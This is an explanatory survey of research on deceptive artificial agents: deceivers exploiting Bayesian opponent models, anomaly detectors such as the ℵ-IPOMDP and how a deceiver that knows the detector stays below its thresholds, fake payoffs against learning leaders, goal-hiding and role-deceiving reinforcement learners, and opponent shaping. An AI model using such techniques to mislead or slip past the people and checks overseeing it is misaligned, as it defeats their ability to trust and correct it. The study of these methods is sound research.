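The deceiver plays scissors every round. Both types play scissors with the same probability, so the posterior stays at one half each, and the modeler keeps playing paper and loses every round. A modeler that counted actions would soon switch to rock. Under either type, ten scissors in a row have a probability of one in ten billion, but the posterior doesn't reflect this, because it only compares how well the types explain the record. If the deceiver then plays rock once, the modeler becomes 89 percent sure that it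 is facing the rock type.

The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) points out that a modeler can put all its probability on a model that is almost arbitrarily wrong, as long as that model gives some nonzero probability to whatever the opponent did. For the same reason, according to *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015), a modeler cannot reject a hypothesis outright while it allows every move so far. An honest opponent whose type is missing from the modeler's list causes the same trouble, as in Ganzfried's example of the player who mixed evenly, but a deceiver can look for such a gap on purpose.

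### Depth of mentalising

Giving an agent a longer list of possible opponents helps, but its depth of mentalising still excludes some of them. *Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others, and *depth of mentalising* is the number of levels of "I think that you think" that an agent represents. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) numbers the depths from −1. An agent of depth −1 has no model of other agents and only reacts to what happens. An agent of depth 0 assumes that its opponent has depth −1 and infers which of several such opponents it faces. An agent of depth 1 assumes that its opponent has depth 0, so it represents the opponent's beliefs and can simulate how its own moves will change them. In general, an agent of depth *k* models opponents of depth *k* −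 1.

A modeler of depth 0 cannot include a deceiver of depth 1 among the opponent types it considers. The deceiver chooses its next move by simulating the modeler, so a correct model of the deceiver has to contain a model of the modeler, which has to contain the modeler's model of the deceiver, and so on. An agent of finite depth must stop this nesting at some level, and a deeper opponent can exploit what the agent leaves unmodeled.

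This limit applies to agents that reason through a fixed hierarchy of models. Alon and colleagues mention earlier work in which an agent learned from experience how to respond to opponents that reason more deeply, but could not recognize when it needed to. An agent can also use more computation to reason one level deeper, but so can its opponent.

### A generous opening in the ultimatum game

In the *ultimatum game*, a sender receives a sum of money and offers a share to a receiver. If the receiver accepts, they divide the money that way; otherwise, both get nothing. Alon and colleagues simulated pairs of agents that played this game 12 times in a row. The sum was 1 each time, and offers ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

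The receiver is a depth-0 modeler that considers three types of sender. One type picks every offer uniformly at random. The other two want money. They start with a low offer, raise it if the receiver rejects it, and repeat it if the receiver accepts. They stop raising their offers once they would keep less than a threshold, 0.1 for one type and 0.5 for the other.

The receiver handles these three types well. A first offer near zero suggests a threshold sender, so the receiver then rejects offers in order to raise later ones. A random sender ignores rejections, so the best response is to accept everything.

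The deceiver is a sender of depth 1. Like the threshold senders, it has a threshold of 0.1 or 0.5, but it can also simulate the receiver's beliefs. It would profit from a receiver that accepts everything, so it imitates the random sender by opening with a fairly high offer. Suppose the offer is one half, the three types start out equally likely, and the threshold senders choose with the same degree of randomness as the receiver. A threshold sender would then open with one half about 0.4 percent of the time, and a random sender one time in eleven. This single offer raises the receiver's estimate of the probability that the sender is random from one third to 91 percent.

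After the opening, the deceiver cuts its offers sharply, but the receiver still believes that it is random. A random sender is as likely to offer 0.1 as any other amount. The threshold types explain the offers worse, because threshold senders raise or repeat their offers and do not drop from 0.5 to 0.1. In the simulations, the receiver considered the random type more likely than the threshold types through all 12 trials.

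A receiver that accepts everything from a random sender should get 0.5 per trial on average. A deceiver with a threshold of 0.1 kept about 40 percent more than the receiver expected, and one with a threshold of 0.5 kept about 70 percent more, but the receiver did not change its behavior. The high opening offer was a one-trial teaching phase that cost the deceiver only part of that trial's money.

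The same trick also appears in another game. In an earlier study that Alon and colleagues describe, a buyer feigned interest in an item it did not want. The seller misjudged the buyer's tastes and offered a lower price on the item the buyer did want.

They call a policy deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. The deceiver expects it to earn at least as much as any other policy.
2. During some set of trials, the victim considers another type at least as likely as the deceiver's true type. If θ† is the true type and *h* the record so far, there is another type θ* with P(θ* | *h*) ≥ P(θ† | *h*).
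3. The false belief leads the victim to act against its own interest. The ideal measure compares the victim's reward with what an agent deep enough to see through the trick would have earned. The victim can't compute that, so it uses the reward it received minus the reward it expected.

Any opponent whose true type is missing from the victim's list meets the second condition, even an honest one. The victim gives that type zero probability throughout, so it always considers some listed type at least as likely. Bad luck can meet the practical version of the third condition, since it also leaves a victim with less than it expected. The definition requires the deceiver to create the false belief *knowingly*, which the victim cannot observe. It is therefore hard to build an alarm that only deceivers set off.

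### An alarm for opponents that are not on the list

The receiver can't work out what the deceiver is doing, but it can predict what each type it considers would do and compare those predictions with what happens. Alon and colleagues add such a check to the interactive partially observable Markov decision process (IPOMDP), a standard framework for agents with nested beliefs. The result, ℵ-IPOMDP (read "aleph-IPOMDP"), combines an anomaly detector with a fallback policy for when the detector has rejected every type.

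After each trial, the detector puts each type through two tests. The first concerns the opponent's actions. Its simplest version compares how often the opponent has made each move with how often the type should make it:

|observed share − expected share| ≤ δ × expected share,

where δ sets how much deviation the detector tolerates.

This comparison is too strict for a short match. A random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers with probability 1/11. If δ is less than 1, an offer that never appears breaks the rule, yet an honest random sender makes all 11 offers within 12 trials in fewer than one match in a thousand. Alon and colleagues therefore let δ change as the match goes on. The comparison also assumes that each move is independent of earlier ones, which isn't true of a sender that raises its offer after a rejection.

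For the ultimatum game they use file compression instead. The receiver simulates many sequences of offers for each type, compresses each with gzip, and records how much it shrinks. It then compresses the real sequence. If δ is 0.1, the result must lie between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the simulated ones. A sender who keeps repeating a low offer fails to pass as the random type, because repetitive sequences shrink more than random ones.

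In the second test, the receiver simulates how much it would have earned from each type so far, and its actual total must lie between two percentiles of the simulated totals. A second setting, ω, determines these percentiles. For example, an ω of 0.3 sets them to the 30th and the 70th. This test can catch a sender that the compression test misses, because a varied sequence of low offers may compress about as much as a random one but leaves the receiver with too little money.

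The receiver permanently rules out any type that fails either test, because it assumes that opponents do not change type during a match. Once no type is left, it switches to an *out-of-belief policy*, which does not depend on its beliefs about the opponent. In the ultimatum game, this policy is a *grim trigger*, which rejects every remaining offer. Neither player then earns anything, so the policy is useful mainly as a threat. The deceiver can simulate the receiver, so it knows about the threat and which offers would trigger it.

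Under this threat, the deceiver still posed as a random sender, but it had to vary its offers to pass the first test and make enough generous ones to pass the second. With δ at 0.1 and ω at 0.3, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40 percent. The deceiver eventually triggered the detector by repeating its offers, once further imitation would have lost it more reward than it gained. With δ raised to 0.3, the low-threshold deceiver ended the interaction sooner, and the ratio was still lower than without the detector.

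A lower ratio doesn't mean the receiver earned more. Alon and colleagues tried five values of each setting. Against the low-threshold deceiver, some combinations left the receiver's reward about where it was without the detector, and others cut it by more than half. The high-threshold deceiver took part only if the settings were lenient. Otherwise, the offers it would have needed to make were not worth making, and neither side earned anything. Alon and colleagues describe the outcome as fairer, though possibly less lucrative. With some settings, a receiver that cares only about its own money might earn more by letting itself be deceived.

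### False alarms and deceivers that stay below the threshold

Stricter settings limit the deceiver more, but they also flag honest senders. One passage of the paper treats a small ω as strict, but under its algorithm a larger ω leaves a narrower range. The trade-off can be estimated from the definition of the reward test alone. If the receiver accepts everything, an honest random sender gives it an average of 6 units over 12 trials, with a standard deviation of about 1.1.

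| ω | Honest random senders outside the range after trial 12 | Smallest total that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 10% | 4.2 |
| 0.1 | about 20% | 4.6 |
| 0.3 | about 60% | 5.4 |

At the setting of 0.3 that Alon and colleagues used for their examples, the deceiver can withhold only about a tenth of what an honest random sender would give, but more than half of the honest random senders would fail the test too. The true failure rate is even higher, because the detector repeats the test after every trial and never reinstates a type. Confidence sequences, which a later section explains, are designed for this kind of repeated checking. In the simulations, strict settings also set off the alarm against a random sender and reduced the receiver's average reward. If the alarm goes off after the fourth trial, the receiver loses about 4 of the 6 units it would have earned. No combination of settings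 was best against all three senders in the experiment, one random and two deceptive.

Longer matches ease this trade-off. The honest sender's expected total grows in proportion to the number of trials, but chance variation in that total grows only with the square root of the number of trials. With ω at 0.1, a deceiver can withhold about 23 percent of the honest total over 12 trials and about 2 percent over 1,200.

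Many honest opponents look unusual for reasons other than chance. They may make mistakes, or the modeler may have started with wrong assumptions about how a type behaves. The opponent may also be simpler than the modeler expects, since an agent of depth 2 that lists only opponents of depth 1 can mistake one of depth 0 for an intruder. The reward test also rejects a sender who is too generous. Alon and colleagues compare an overactive detector to paranoia, in which a person sees bad intentions in harmless behavior. They suggest listing opponents of every lower depth and replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a measure of how well the opponent fits the model. The reward test could also ignore totals that are too high, although a deceiver might be generous at first and then betray the receiver near the end.

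They assume throughout that the deceiver knows exactly how the detector works. Such a deceiver can calculate when the alarm will go off and stay just inside the limits, so the detector gives it an incentive to imitate better. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The deceiver's profit is still limited. The receiver is already playing a best response to the imitated type, so the deceiver has to depart from that type's behavior at some point to gain anything. Whatever it gains by underpaying also shows up in the receiver's total.

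The grim trigger works only if the receiver is certain to carry it out. Once the alarm has gone off, any offer above zero is worth more than a rejection, so a receiver that reconsidered would accept. A program can commit to rejecting, but a person might not. The threat also weakens toward the end of the match, because the deceiver has less future income to lose.

### Testing whether a model is correct

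*Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019; first appeared in 2015) addresses the more general question of whether a given model of an opponent is correct at all. It treats the model as a hypothesis in a statistical test, and its method doesn't need a list of alternative types or a theory of what a deceiver might want.

In each round, the model gives a probability for each of the opponent's possible actions, and the modeler draws an imaginary action from those probabilities. If the model is correct, the imaginary sequence and the real one should look alike. Counting the opponent's actions over the whole match is not enough, because the probabilities may change from round to round.

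To compare them, the modeler scores how well each sequence fits the model. One way to do this is to divide the probability of each action in the sequence by the probability of the most likely action in that round, then average the results. The modeler then draws and scores 50 more imaginary sequences to see how much two sequences from the same model normally differ. If the real sequence differs by an amount that would be very rare for imaginary ones, the modeler rejects the model. A step of this calculation took less than 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor in 2014.

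Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first tried the test on opponents that followed random sequences of probabilities and ignored the other player. They ran 1,000 matches of 10,000 rounds, and the modeler had the correct model in half of them. The test's accuracy was often close to 100 percent, even with 20 possible actions. It was bad at rejecting wrong models when its only score compared overall action frequencies, because over a long match all opponents of this kind use each of their actions about equally often. A deceiver could exploit this weakness by keeping its overall frequencies normal while changing when it plays each action.

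The test performed worse against opponents that adapted to the other player. These experiments used 78 small games and three kinds of opponent, including decision trees and neural networks. The test usually accepted correct models but rejected wrong ones inconsistently. Combining the scores differently did not help, because the observed moves did not always contain the evidence needed to expose a wrong model. Suppose an opponent's rule is a decision tree that branches on the modeler's past moves. If the modeler never makes the moves that lead to a certain branch, it never learns what the opponent would do there, and a model that is wrong only about that branch passes every test.

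When the modeler chose its own moves at random, it saw more of the opponent's rule and rejected wrong models much more often, especially for decision trees. Accuracy for neural networks remained fairly low, partly because two different networks can have almost identical probabilities. Mistaking one such network for the other does the modeler little harm.

None of these opponents was trying to pass the test. A deceiver could behave as the model predicts in every situation the modeler is likely to create, and deviate only where the profit is large. To guard against this, the modeler would have to probe by sometimes making moves that aren't its best response, to see how the opponent replies. Random moves against a weak opponent give up part of the winnings that made modeling worthwhile, so the modeler has to weigh those lost winnings against what it could lose to a deceiver.

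After a rejection, the modeler still has to decide what to do next. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* mentions that it can build a new model, perhaps with a different learning method, or fall back on a strategy that protects its worst-case payoff. The modeler can also hedge against wrong type beliefs from the start, which a later section covers.

### Deceivers can be wrong about their victims

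A deceiver relies on a model of its victim, so it can be misled in the same way. Alon and colleagues show this in a zero-sum game with two possible payoff tables, each listing the row player's winnings. One table is picked at random at the start and used for all 12 trials.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First table, Top** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **First table, Bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| **Second table, Top** | 0 | 4 | −2 |
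| **Second table, Bottom** | 0 | 4 | 2 |

In half of the matches, the row player knows which table applies. The column player never knows, and it learns its winnings only at the end. A row player of depth −1 assumes the column player picks at random. It therefore plays Top under the first table, where Top averages 2 and Bottom two thirds, and plays Bottom under the second. A column player of depth 0 infers the table from these moves and chooses the column where it loses nothing, which is Middle under the first table and Left under the second.

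A row player of depth 1 reverses the signal. When the first table applies, it acts as if the second did, so the column player chooses Left and loses 4. On average, the deceiver's reward was 7 points higher than the column player's.

A column player of depth 2 expects this trick. When the deceiver plays Bottom, the column player concludes that the first table applies, answers with Right and wins 2 points. The deceiver has no model of such an opponent, so it attributes the unexpected replies to randomness and keeps losing.

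Alon and colleagues gave the anomaly detector to this row player. Only the test on actions could work, because the rewards stayed hidden. The column player's choices did not fit an opponent of depth 0, so the alarm went off and the row player switched to the row with the better worst case. Under the first table this is Top, which can't lose and is also what an honest row player would choose. The column player's best response was then Middle, and both earned 0. The alarm therefore ended the row player's own deception. Responding to it also meant giving up much less payoff than in the ultimatum game, because a player in a zero-sum game can protect itself without giving up the game value.

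Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Hypergames for Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies with Temporal Logic Objectives*, build a check of this kind into the deceiver's plan. A *hypergame* is a game whose players have different views of what game they are playing, and it is *dynamic* if these views change during play. In their example, a robot on a grid has to visit A and C, and must not enter B before visiting C. An observer tries to stop it by moving a trap between certain squares. The observer doesn't know the whole task. It assumes the robot is heading for A, B or C, and changes its guess when the robot's last few moves fit another destination much better.

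The robot knows how the observer makes these guesses. Its description of the situation includes its own position, the recent moves, its progress on the task and the observer's current guess. From this description it can predict the observer's reply, so it can treat the contest as a planning problem with no other decision-maker. It chooses moves partly for their effect on the guess, so that the observer puts the trap in the wrong place.

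With this plan, the robot completed its task 97.23 percent of the time. When the observer knew the whole task and both sides played equilibrium strategies, the robot succeeded 33.55 percent of the time. Part of this difference comes from the observer not knowing the task, because such an observer would place its trap badly even against a robot that made no effort to mislead it.

The plan is optimal only if the robot's model of how the observer thinks is correct. Li and colleagues therefore have the robot test the model against the observer's moves so far. The robot calculates *L*₀, the probability of those moves under its model, and *L*₁, their probability under the frequencies that fit the record best. If the model is good, the two should be close. The robot rejects the model if −2 ln(*L*₀/*L*₁) exceeds a standard statistical cutoff.

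In their demonstration, the observer followed the model for four steps and then moved at random. The robot detected the change at the seventh step. This was an easy case because the model predicted a single move in each situation, so any other move had zero probability. An observer that had seen through the plan could keep making the predicted moves until a surprise would do the most damage, and the robot's test would not detect anything before then.

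### Faking payoffs to a leader that learns

To find the best strategy to announce, a Stackelberg leader has to know how the other player, the *follower*, will respond, which depends on the follower's payoffs. A leader that doesn't know these payoffs can try different strategies and learn from the responses. The leader is then the modeler, and the follower can mislead it by responding as if its payoffs were different.

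*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a ranger who can patrol one of two conservation areas and a poacher who attacks one of them. The poacher's type depends on changing black-market prices and is equally likely to be A or B. Each cell lists the payoffs of the ranger, a type A poacher and a type B poacher, in that order.

| | Attack area 1 | Attack area 2 |
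|---|---|---|
| **Patrol area 1** | 1, −1, −1 | −1, 1/3, 1 |
| **Patrol area 2** | −1, 3, 1 | 0.99, −1, −1 |

Against type A, the ranger should patrol area 1 three quarters of the time. The poacher then expects a payoff of 0 from attacking either area. Gan and colleagues make the usual assumption that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, so the poacher attacks area 1 and the ranger averages 0.5. Against type B, the ranger should divide its time equally, and both sides average 0. An honest poacher would reveal its type by its replies, and the ranger would average 0.25 over the two types.

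But a type A poacher does better by replying as type B would, because the ranger then divides its time equally, and the poacher attacks area 1 and averages 1 instead of 0. Type B gains nothing from lying, so the ranger sees type B behavior from both types and averages 0.

The ranger can counter this deception by announcing in advance what it will do for each type it might detect, and by designing this *menu* so that a poacher gains nothing by lying. Gan and colleagues change only the entry for type B. The ranger patrols area 1 very slightly more than half the time, so a type B poacher now prefers area 2. This lowers the ranger's average payoff against type B by 0.005. A type A poacher who wants to pass for type B must now attack area 2 as well, where it loses a third of a point on average, so it does better by being honest. The ranger averages 0.2475, almost as much as if neither type could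 lie. With the best single patrol strategy for both types, it would average 0.

The menu works because the liar has to behave like the type it imitates, and the ranger can make that behavior unpleasant for the liar. The ranger must also know the possible types and their probabilities, and be able to commit to the whole menu. Gan and colleagues prove that finding a menu even meaningfully close to the best one is NP-hard in general, although the problem is easy if followers are honest. It is also easy if the leader may choose at random among several strategies for each type and considers only menus that make honesty the best choice for every type.

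A leader can lose a lot by ignoring the possibility of lies. In another of their examples, a leader gets almost nothing if it believes its follower, but 0.5 if it plans for lies. A lie can also help the leader, though. Gan and colleagues describe a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the leader would normally defect and both players would get −2. If the follower convincingly pretends to prefer mutual cooperation, the leader can safely commit to cooperating, and both get −1.

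In these examples, the follower can only imitate a type on the leader's list. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, let the follower invent any payoffs. In one of their games, the leader gets 1 if it plays Top and the follower plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The follower gets 1 if it plays Left against Bottom and 0 if it plays Left against Top. If it plays Right, it gets a small fixed payoff, say 0.1, whatever the leader plays.

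The leader wants to play Top as often as it can without making the follower choose Right. If the follower is honest, the leader plays Top 90 percent of the time, and the follower gets 0.1. If the follower instead acts as if Right were worth 0.99, the leader has to play Bottom 99 percent of the time to keep the follower on Left. The follower's true payoff rises to 0.99, and the leader's falls from 0.9 to 0.01.

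Birmpas and colleagues prove that a follower can always find nearly optimal fake payoffs quickly, however many actions the players have. By contrast, the count-based learners of the previous section are hard to deceive optimally in large games. The follower's calculation is easier because the follower chooses one false identity and keeps to it, instead of planning a long sequence of moves.

As long as the follower keeps acting on the fake payoffs, it still cannot push the leader below the leader's *maximin value*, the most the leader can secure whatever the follower does. The leader can always switch to the strategy that secures this amount, so it will never accept less. In a zero-sum game, the maximin value is the game value, so the follower gains nothing by faking payoffs. In the Top and Bottom game, the leader's maximin value is 0, so the guarantee is worthless.

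The leader can also check whether the replies are consistent with any payoffs at all. If Left is the follower's best reply when the leader plays Top 20 percent of the time, and again at 60 percent, it must also be a best reply at 40 percent. A follower that clearly prefers Right at 40 percent has not answered honestly every time. This check can expose a crude lie in which the follower cooperates with the single strategy it wants the leader to choose and answers every other strategy as harmfully as possible. But Birmpas and colleagues show that the follower can do just as well with replies that pass the check.

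## Reinforcement-learning policies that mislead an observer or a learner

The deceivers described so far calculated their plans from a description of the game, but a deceiver can also learn by trial and error. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent acts, receives a number called a *reward*, and gradually changes its *policy* (its rule for choosing an action in each situation) to collect more reward over time. For each action in each situation, many methods estimate a *Q-value*, the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and plays well afterward. A *model-based* method calculates these values from the known rules of the environment, while a *model-free* method estimates them from experience.

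Designers have introduced deception into reinforcement learning in several ways. They can make the agent prefer actions that keep an observer uncertain about its goal, or give it extra reward for actions that would cause others to form a false belief. They can also reward the agent only for its winnings and train it against an opponent that is itself learning, in which case the agent may learn to mislead the opponent because doing so increases its winnings.

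### Hiding a destination

*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that has to reach a destination without revealing which one it is. The observer knows the possible destinations, sees every step, and works out how likely each destination is, much as an opponent modeler does with a list of types. The agent tries to hide its real destination rather than suggest a particular false one.

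Let *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) be the value of action *a* in situation *s* if destination *i* were the real one. For a record *o* of the agent's moves so far, Liu and colleagues define

Δᵢ(*o*) = Σ over (*s*, *a*) in *o* of [ *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − max over *a*′ of *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*′) ].

This is zero if every move was the best one for reaching *i*, and negative otherwise. If all destinations start out equally likely, the observer's probability for *i* is

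P(*i* | *o*) = exp(Δᵢ(*o*)) / Σⱼ exp(Δⱼ(*o*)).

The agent works out how each move would change these probabilities. It picks the move that leaves the highest *entropy*, −Σᵢ P(*i* | *o*) log₂ P(*i* | *o*). Entropy is zero when the observer is certain of the destination and highest when all destinations look equally likely.

Suppose there are three possible destinations and the agent is about to take its first step. A step straight toward the real destination adds no length to that route but lengthens the routes to the other two by 2 units each. It would raise the probability the observer assigns to the real destination from 33 to 79 percent and cut the entropy from 1.58 to 0.96. The agent instead takes a step that lengthens all three routes by 1 unit, because this leaves the observer's probabilities unchanged.

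An agent that only maximized entropy might never arrive. Liu and colleagues therefore allow only moves that make progress toward the real destination, and they drop a fake destination from the calculation when a move leads away from it. Without this second rule, the agent zigzagged between destinations. Once the agent has dropped every fake destination, its path fits only the real one, and it has no reason to make detours.

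They tested the method on 40 path-planning maps and 10 Pacman mazes. They measured deception as the observer's probability for the most likely fake destination minus its probability for the real one, averaged over the path. An honest agent scored −0.24 and the ambiguous agent −0.16, so on average the observer still gave the real destination a higher probability than any fake one. A second method, which mixed in irrational moves, scored −0.009, making the two probabilities nearly equal on average, but some of its paths were more than four times as long as the direct route.

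Liu and colleagues also showed partial paths to 69 people and told them that the agent might be hiding its destination. With three possible destinations, people who had seen three quarters of the path identified the ambiguous agent's destination about as well as the honest agent's, but the deception worked better with five. The warning also made people suspicious of honest agents. Early in the path, they tended to rate a fake destination above the real one even when the agent was heading straight for its goal.

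### Practicing along the deceptive path

On the path-planning maps, Liu and colleagues calculated the Q-values by *value iteration*, a model-based method that covers every position on a known map. Lewis and Miller (2023), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, found that the ambiguity method works badly when the agent has to learn these values from experience. The method trains a separate honest sub-agent for each destination, and each sub-agent trains mostly on the direct route to its own destination. The deceptive path runs between these routes, through positions where the sub-agents have trained little and their estimates are poor.

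Lewis and Miller's replacement, the *deceptive exploration ambiguity model* (DEAM), trains all the sub-agents together. Each one proposes a move, and the ambiguity rule chooses among the proposals both during and after training, so the sub-agents train along deceptive paths. Every sub-agent learns from every move, whichever sub-agent proposed it. Early in training the choice is partly random, because the rule would otherwise choose moves from a sub-agent with exaggerated Q-values too often.

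DEAM reached the real destination at 1.1 times the cost of the direct path, compared with 1.6 times for a model-free version of the older method. DEAM also works when the agent can choose any speed and direction, because it compares only a few proposed moves. The older method has to compare every possible action, which is impossible when there are infinitely many.

### When the observer gives chase

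In these tests the observer only watched. Lewis and Miller also ran an experiment in which it could act on what it inferred. The agent carries something valuable to a destination, and a pirate tries to intercept it. The pirate estimates the destination from the agent's moves and heads for the likeliest one. Both take one step at a time and have the same moves available. Lewis and Miller used 40 settings on a grid and 32 with continuous movement, and ran each with 10 random starting placements, for 720 trials. On the grid, the pirate caught the agents at these rates:

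| Agent | Caught by the pirate |
|---|---|
| DEAM | 54.0% |
| Ambiguity method with value iteration | 57.1% |
| Honest agent | 64.5% |
| Ambiguity method, model-free | 79.5% |

With 400 grid trials per agent, chance could easily produce the three-point gap between the first two agents. DEAM's ten-point lead over the honest agent is harder to attribute to chance, but the pirate still caught DEAM more than half the time. The older model-free agent did much worse than if it had not tried to deceive, because its poor Q-values led it to make moves that neither confused the pirate nor brought the agent closer to its destination.

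Even well-trained deception sometimes hurt the agent, because a detour takes time and helps only if the pirate goes somewhere else. Lewis and Miller found that this failed in two ways. In some trials, the detour made the pirate less sure of the real destination, but the pirate still ranked it most likely. A pirate whose confidence falls from 90 to 60 percent follows the same path as before, and the agent has lost a step. In other trials, the pirate switched to a fake destination, but it lay on the pirate's way to the real one.

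DEAM doesn't account for the pirate's position, so it cannot distinguish a useful detour from a wasted one. The grid robot in the previous section had an advantage because it planned for the observer's response to a wrong guess as well as for the guess itself. The pirate also assumed that the agent was not trying to deceive it, which made it easier to deceive.

### Rewarding false beliefs about a role

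In party games such as Werewolf, players have secret roles and must cooperate without knowing who is on their side. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, built a game of this kind for reinforcement-learning agents. In their scenario, four blue soldiers know where a general is and must drag him to the edge of the map, which takes two of them. One red soldier must find and shoot the general. One green player gathers wood and has no stake in the fight. Players see only a few squares around them, and only red can see which team the others are on. The players cannot talk, so red can deceive the others only by how it moves and shoots.

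Red receives the ordinary reward of the game plus a bonus for misleading the others. For an action *a* that another player might learn of, the bonus is

−log ρ, where ρ = π_red(*a*) / Σ over roles *z* of π_z(*a*) P(*z*).

Here π_z(*a*) is the probability that a player with role *z* would take this action, and P(*z*) is the other player's current belief that red has role *z*. By Bayes' rule, ρ is the factor by which the action multiplies the other player's belief in red's true role. The bonus is positive if that belief falls and negative if it rises.

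Suppose a blue player thinks another player is equally likely to have any of the three roles. If a red player would fire a certain shot 60 percent of the time and players in the other roles 10 percent of the time, firing it raises the blue player's belief that the other player is red from 33 to 75 percent, and the bonus is −0.81. If a green player would gather wood 70 percent of the time and players in the other roles 10 percent of the time, gathering wood lowers that belief from 33 to 11 percent, and the bonus is 1.10.

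Red can't see what the others believe, so a second neural network learns to predict what each player predicts about red. This network has to account for what that player knows, because shooting toward the general looks suspicious to someone who knows he is there but may look harmless to someone who doesn't. The policy needs the network only during training, so a trained red player can still play deceptively without estimating anyone's beliefs.

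Aitchison and colleagues trained four sets of agents with the bonus, set to supply about a quarter of red's reward, and four without it. Blue players assigned an average probability of 0.617 to other players' true roles when red had trained with the bonus, and 0.707 when it had not. A blue player who relied only on the number of players on each team would score 0.659. The deceptive red players thus seem to have made blue's guesses less accurate than guesses based on team sizes alone, but the uncertainty was about ±0.08, so the experiment does not establish this.

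Red gained little from the confusion. The bonus raised its average score from −8.71 to −7.21, and only at the end of training. A win was worth 10 points and a loss −10, so red still lost most of its games. Blue took longer to learn a winning strategy against deceptive opponents but eventually did as well as before.

Red players did not learn to deceive without the bonus, either because deception helped little in this scenario or because it was hard to discover. The green players, who never received a bonus, became increasingly deceptive. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red players had learned to pass as green, so green players had to stop looking green to keep blue from shooting them.

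### Shaping an opponent that keeps learning

In both lines of work, the designers rewarded agents for causing doubt or error in others, which only sometimes raised the agents' scores. In *opponent shaping*, the agent is instead rewarded for its own winnings. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines shaping as acting to manipulate the other player's learning and, through it, that player's later behavior. This definition includes honest incentives as well as tricks.

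The usual test is the *iterated prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

A *naive learner* treats the other player's current policy as fixed and changes its own in small steps that would earn more against that policy. Two naive learners usually end up defecting against each other, and each earns about −2 a round.

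Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first well-known shaping method, LOLA. Write θ₁ for the numbers that define the agent's policy, θ₂ for those that define its opponent's, and *V*¹ and *V*² for the two players' expected total rewards. A naive learner changes θ₁ so as to raise *V*¹(θ₁, θ₂). LOLA instead tries to raise *V*¹(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its reward after the opponent has taken one more learning step Δθ₂. Its own step is

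δ ∇₁*V*¹ + δη (∇₂*V*¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂*V*²,

where δ and η are step sizes and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are rates of change with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. The first term is the naive learner's step. In the second, ∇₁∇₂*V*² describes how a change in the agent's policy would redirect the opponent's next step, and ∇₂*V*¹ describes how much the agent gains from each such redirection.

Two LOLA agents learned *tit-for-tat* in 81 percent of runs, compared with 21 percent for two naive learners. Tit-for-tat means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. LOLA has to know the opponent's policy or estimate it from past moves, and it was less reliable when it used an estimate. It also assumes that the opponent is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes this behavior as "arrogant", because each agent assumes it can shape the other without having to adapt.

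### Planning over the opponent's whole education

LOLA looks only one learning step ahead. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduces M-FOS, which plans over many steps by treating the opponent's learning as a second game on top of the first. The inner game is one episode of the prisoner's dilemma, made up of many rounds, and the outer game lasts 100 episodes. After each episode, the opponent takes a learning step, and M-FOS uses both players' latest policies to choose the policy it will play next. Its reward is the total over all 100 episodes, so it can give up points early on if that raises the total. M-FOS learns to choose better policies by repeating the outer game against fresh opponents.

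M-FOS doesn't need to know the opponent's learning rule, a feature that *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) singles out in a case study. In these small games it does see the opponent's policy, however. These are the average rewards that Lu and colleagues report:

| First player and second player | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
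| LOLA and LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS and naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

A naive learner does better against LOLA, scoring −1.52 instead of −1.98. Against M-FOS it scores below the −2 it could have secured by always defecting. M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the learner mostly cooperates, then alternates between defecting and a policy that slightly rewards cooperation. The learner keeps adjusting to the policy it has just faced, but by then M-FOS has switched to the other one. M-FOS loses almost nothing by first teaching the learner to cooperate, because mutual cooperation gives it a higher payoff than the mutual defection it would otherwise get.

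The result against LOLA is less robust because it depends on the optimization method. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two methods and reported the better score for each opponent. The LOLA result in the table came from a genetic algorithm. With the other method, M-FOS and LOLA scored about the same, at −1.03 and −1.02. M-FOS exploited the naive learner with both methods.

A shaper can also lose to another shaper that commits first. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other. Each gains by going straight if the other swerves, but both lose 100 points if they crash. LOLA tends to go straight from its first learning step. When M-FOS had to start from a random policy, it gave way and averaged −0.94, while LOLA averaged 0.87. When M-FOS could choose its opening policy, it averaged 0.5 and LOLA averaged −1.5. Two LOLA agents averaged about −86 each, because each kept expecting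 the other to swerve.

Lu and colleagues also tried a game in which two players collect colored coins on a small grid, and when one takes a coin of the other's color, the other loses 2 points. M-FOS played against a neural network with a standard learning method and observed only the effects of that opponent's moves. M-FOS scored 44.26 and the learner −24.62, but the learner also came to pick up more coins of its own color, so M-FOS had made its opponent more cooperative while taking advantage of it.

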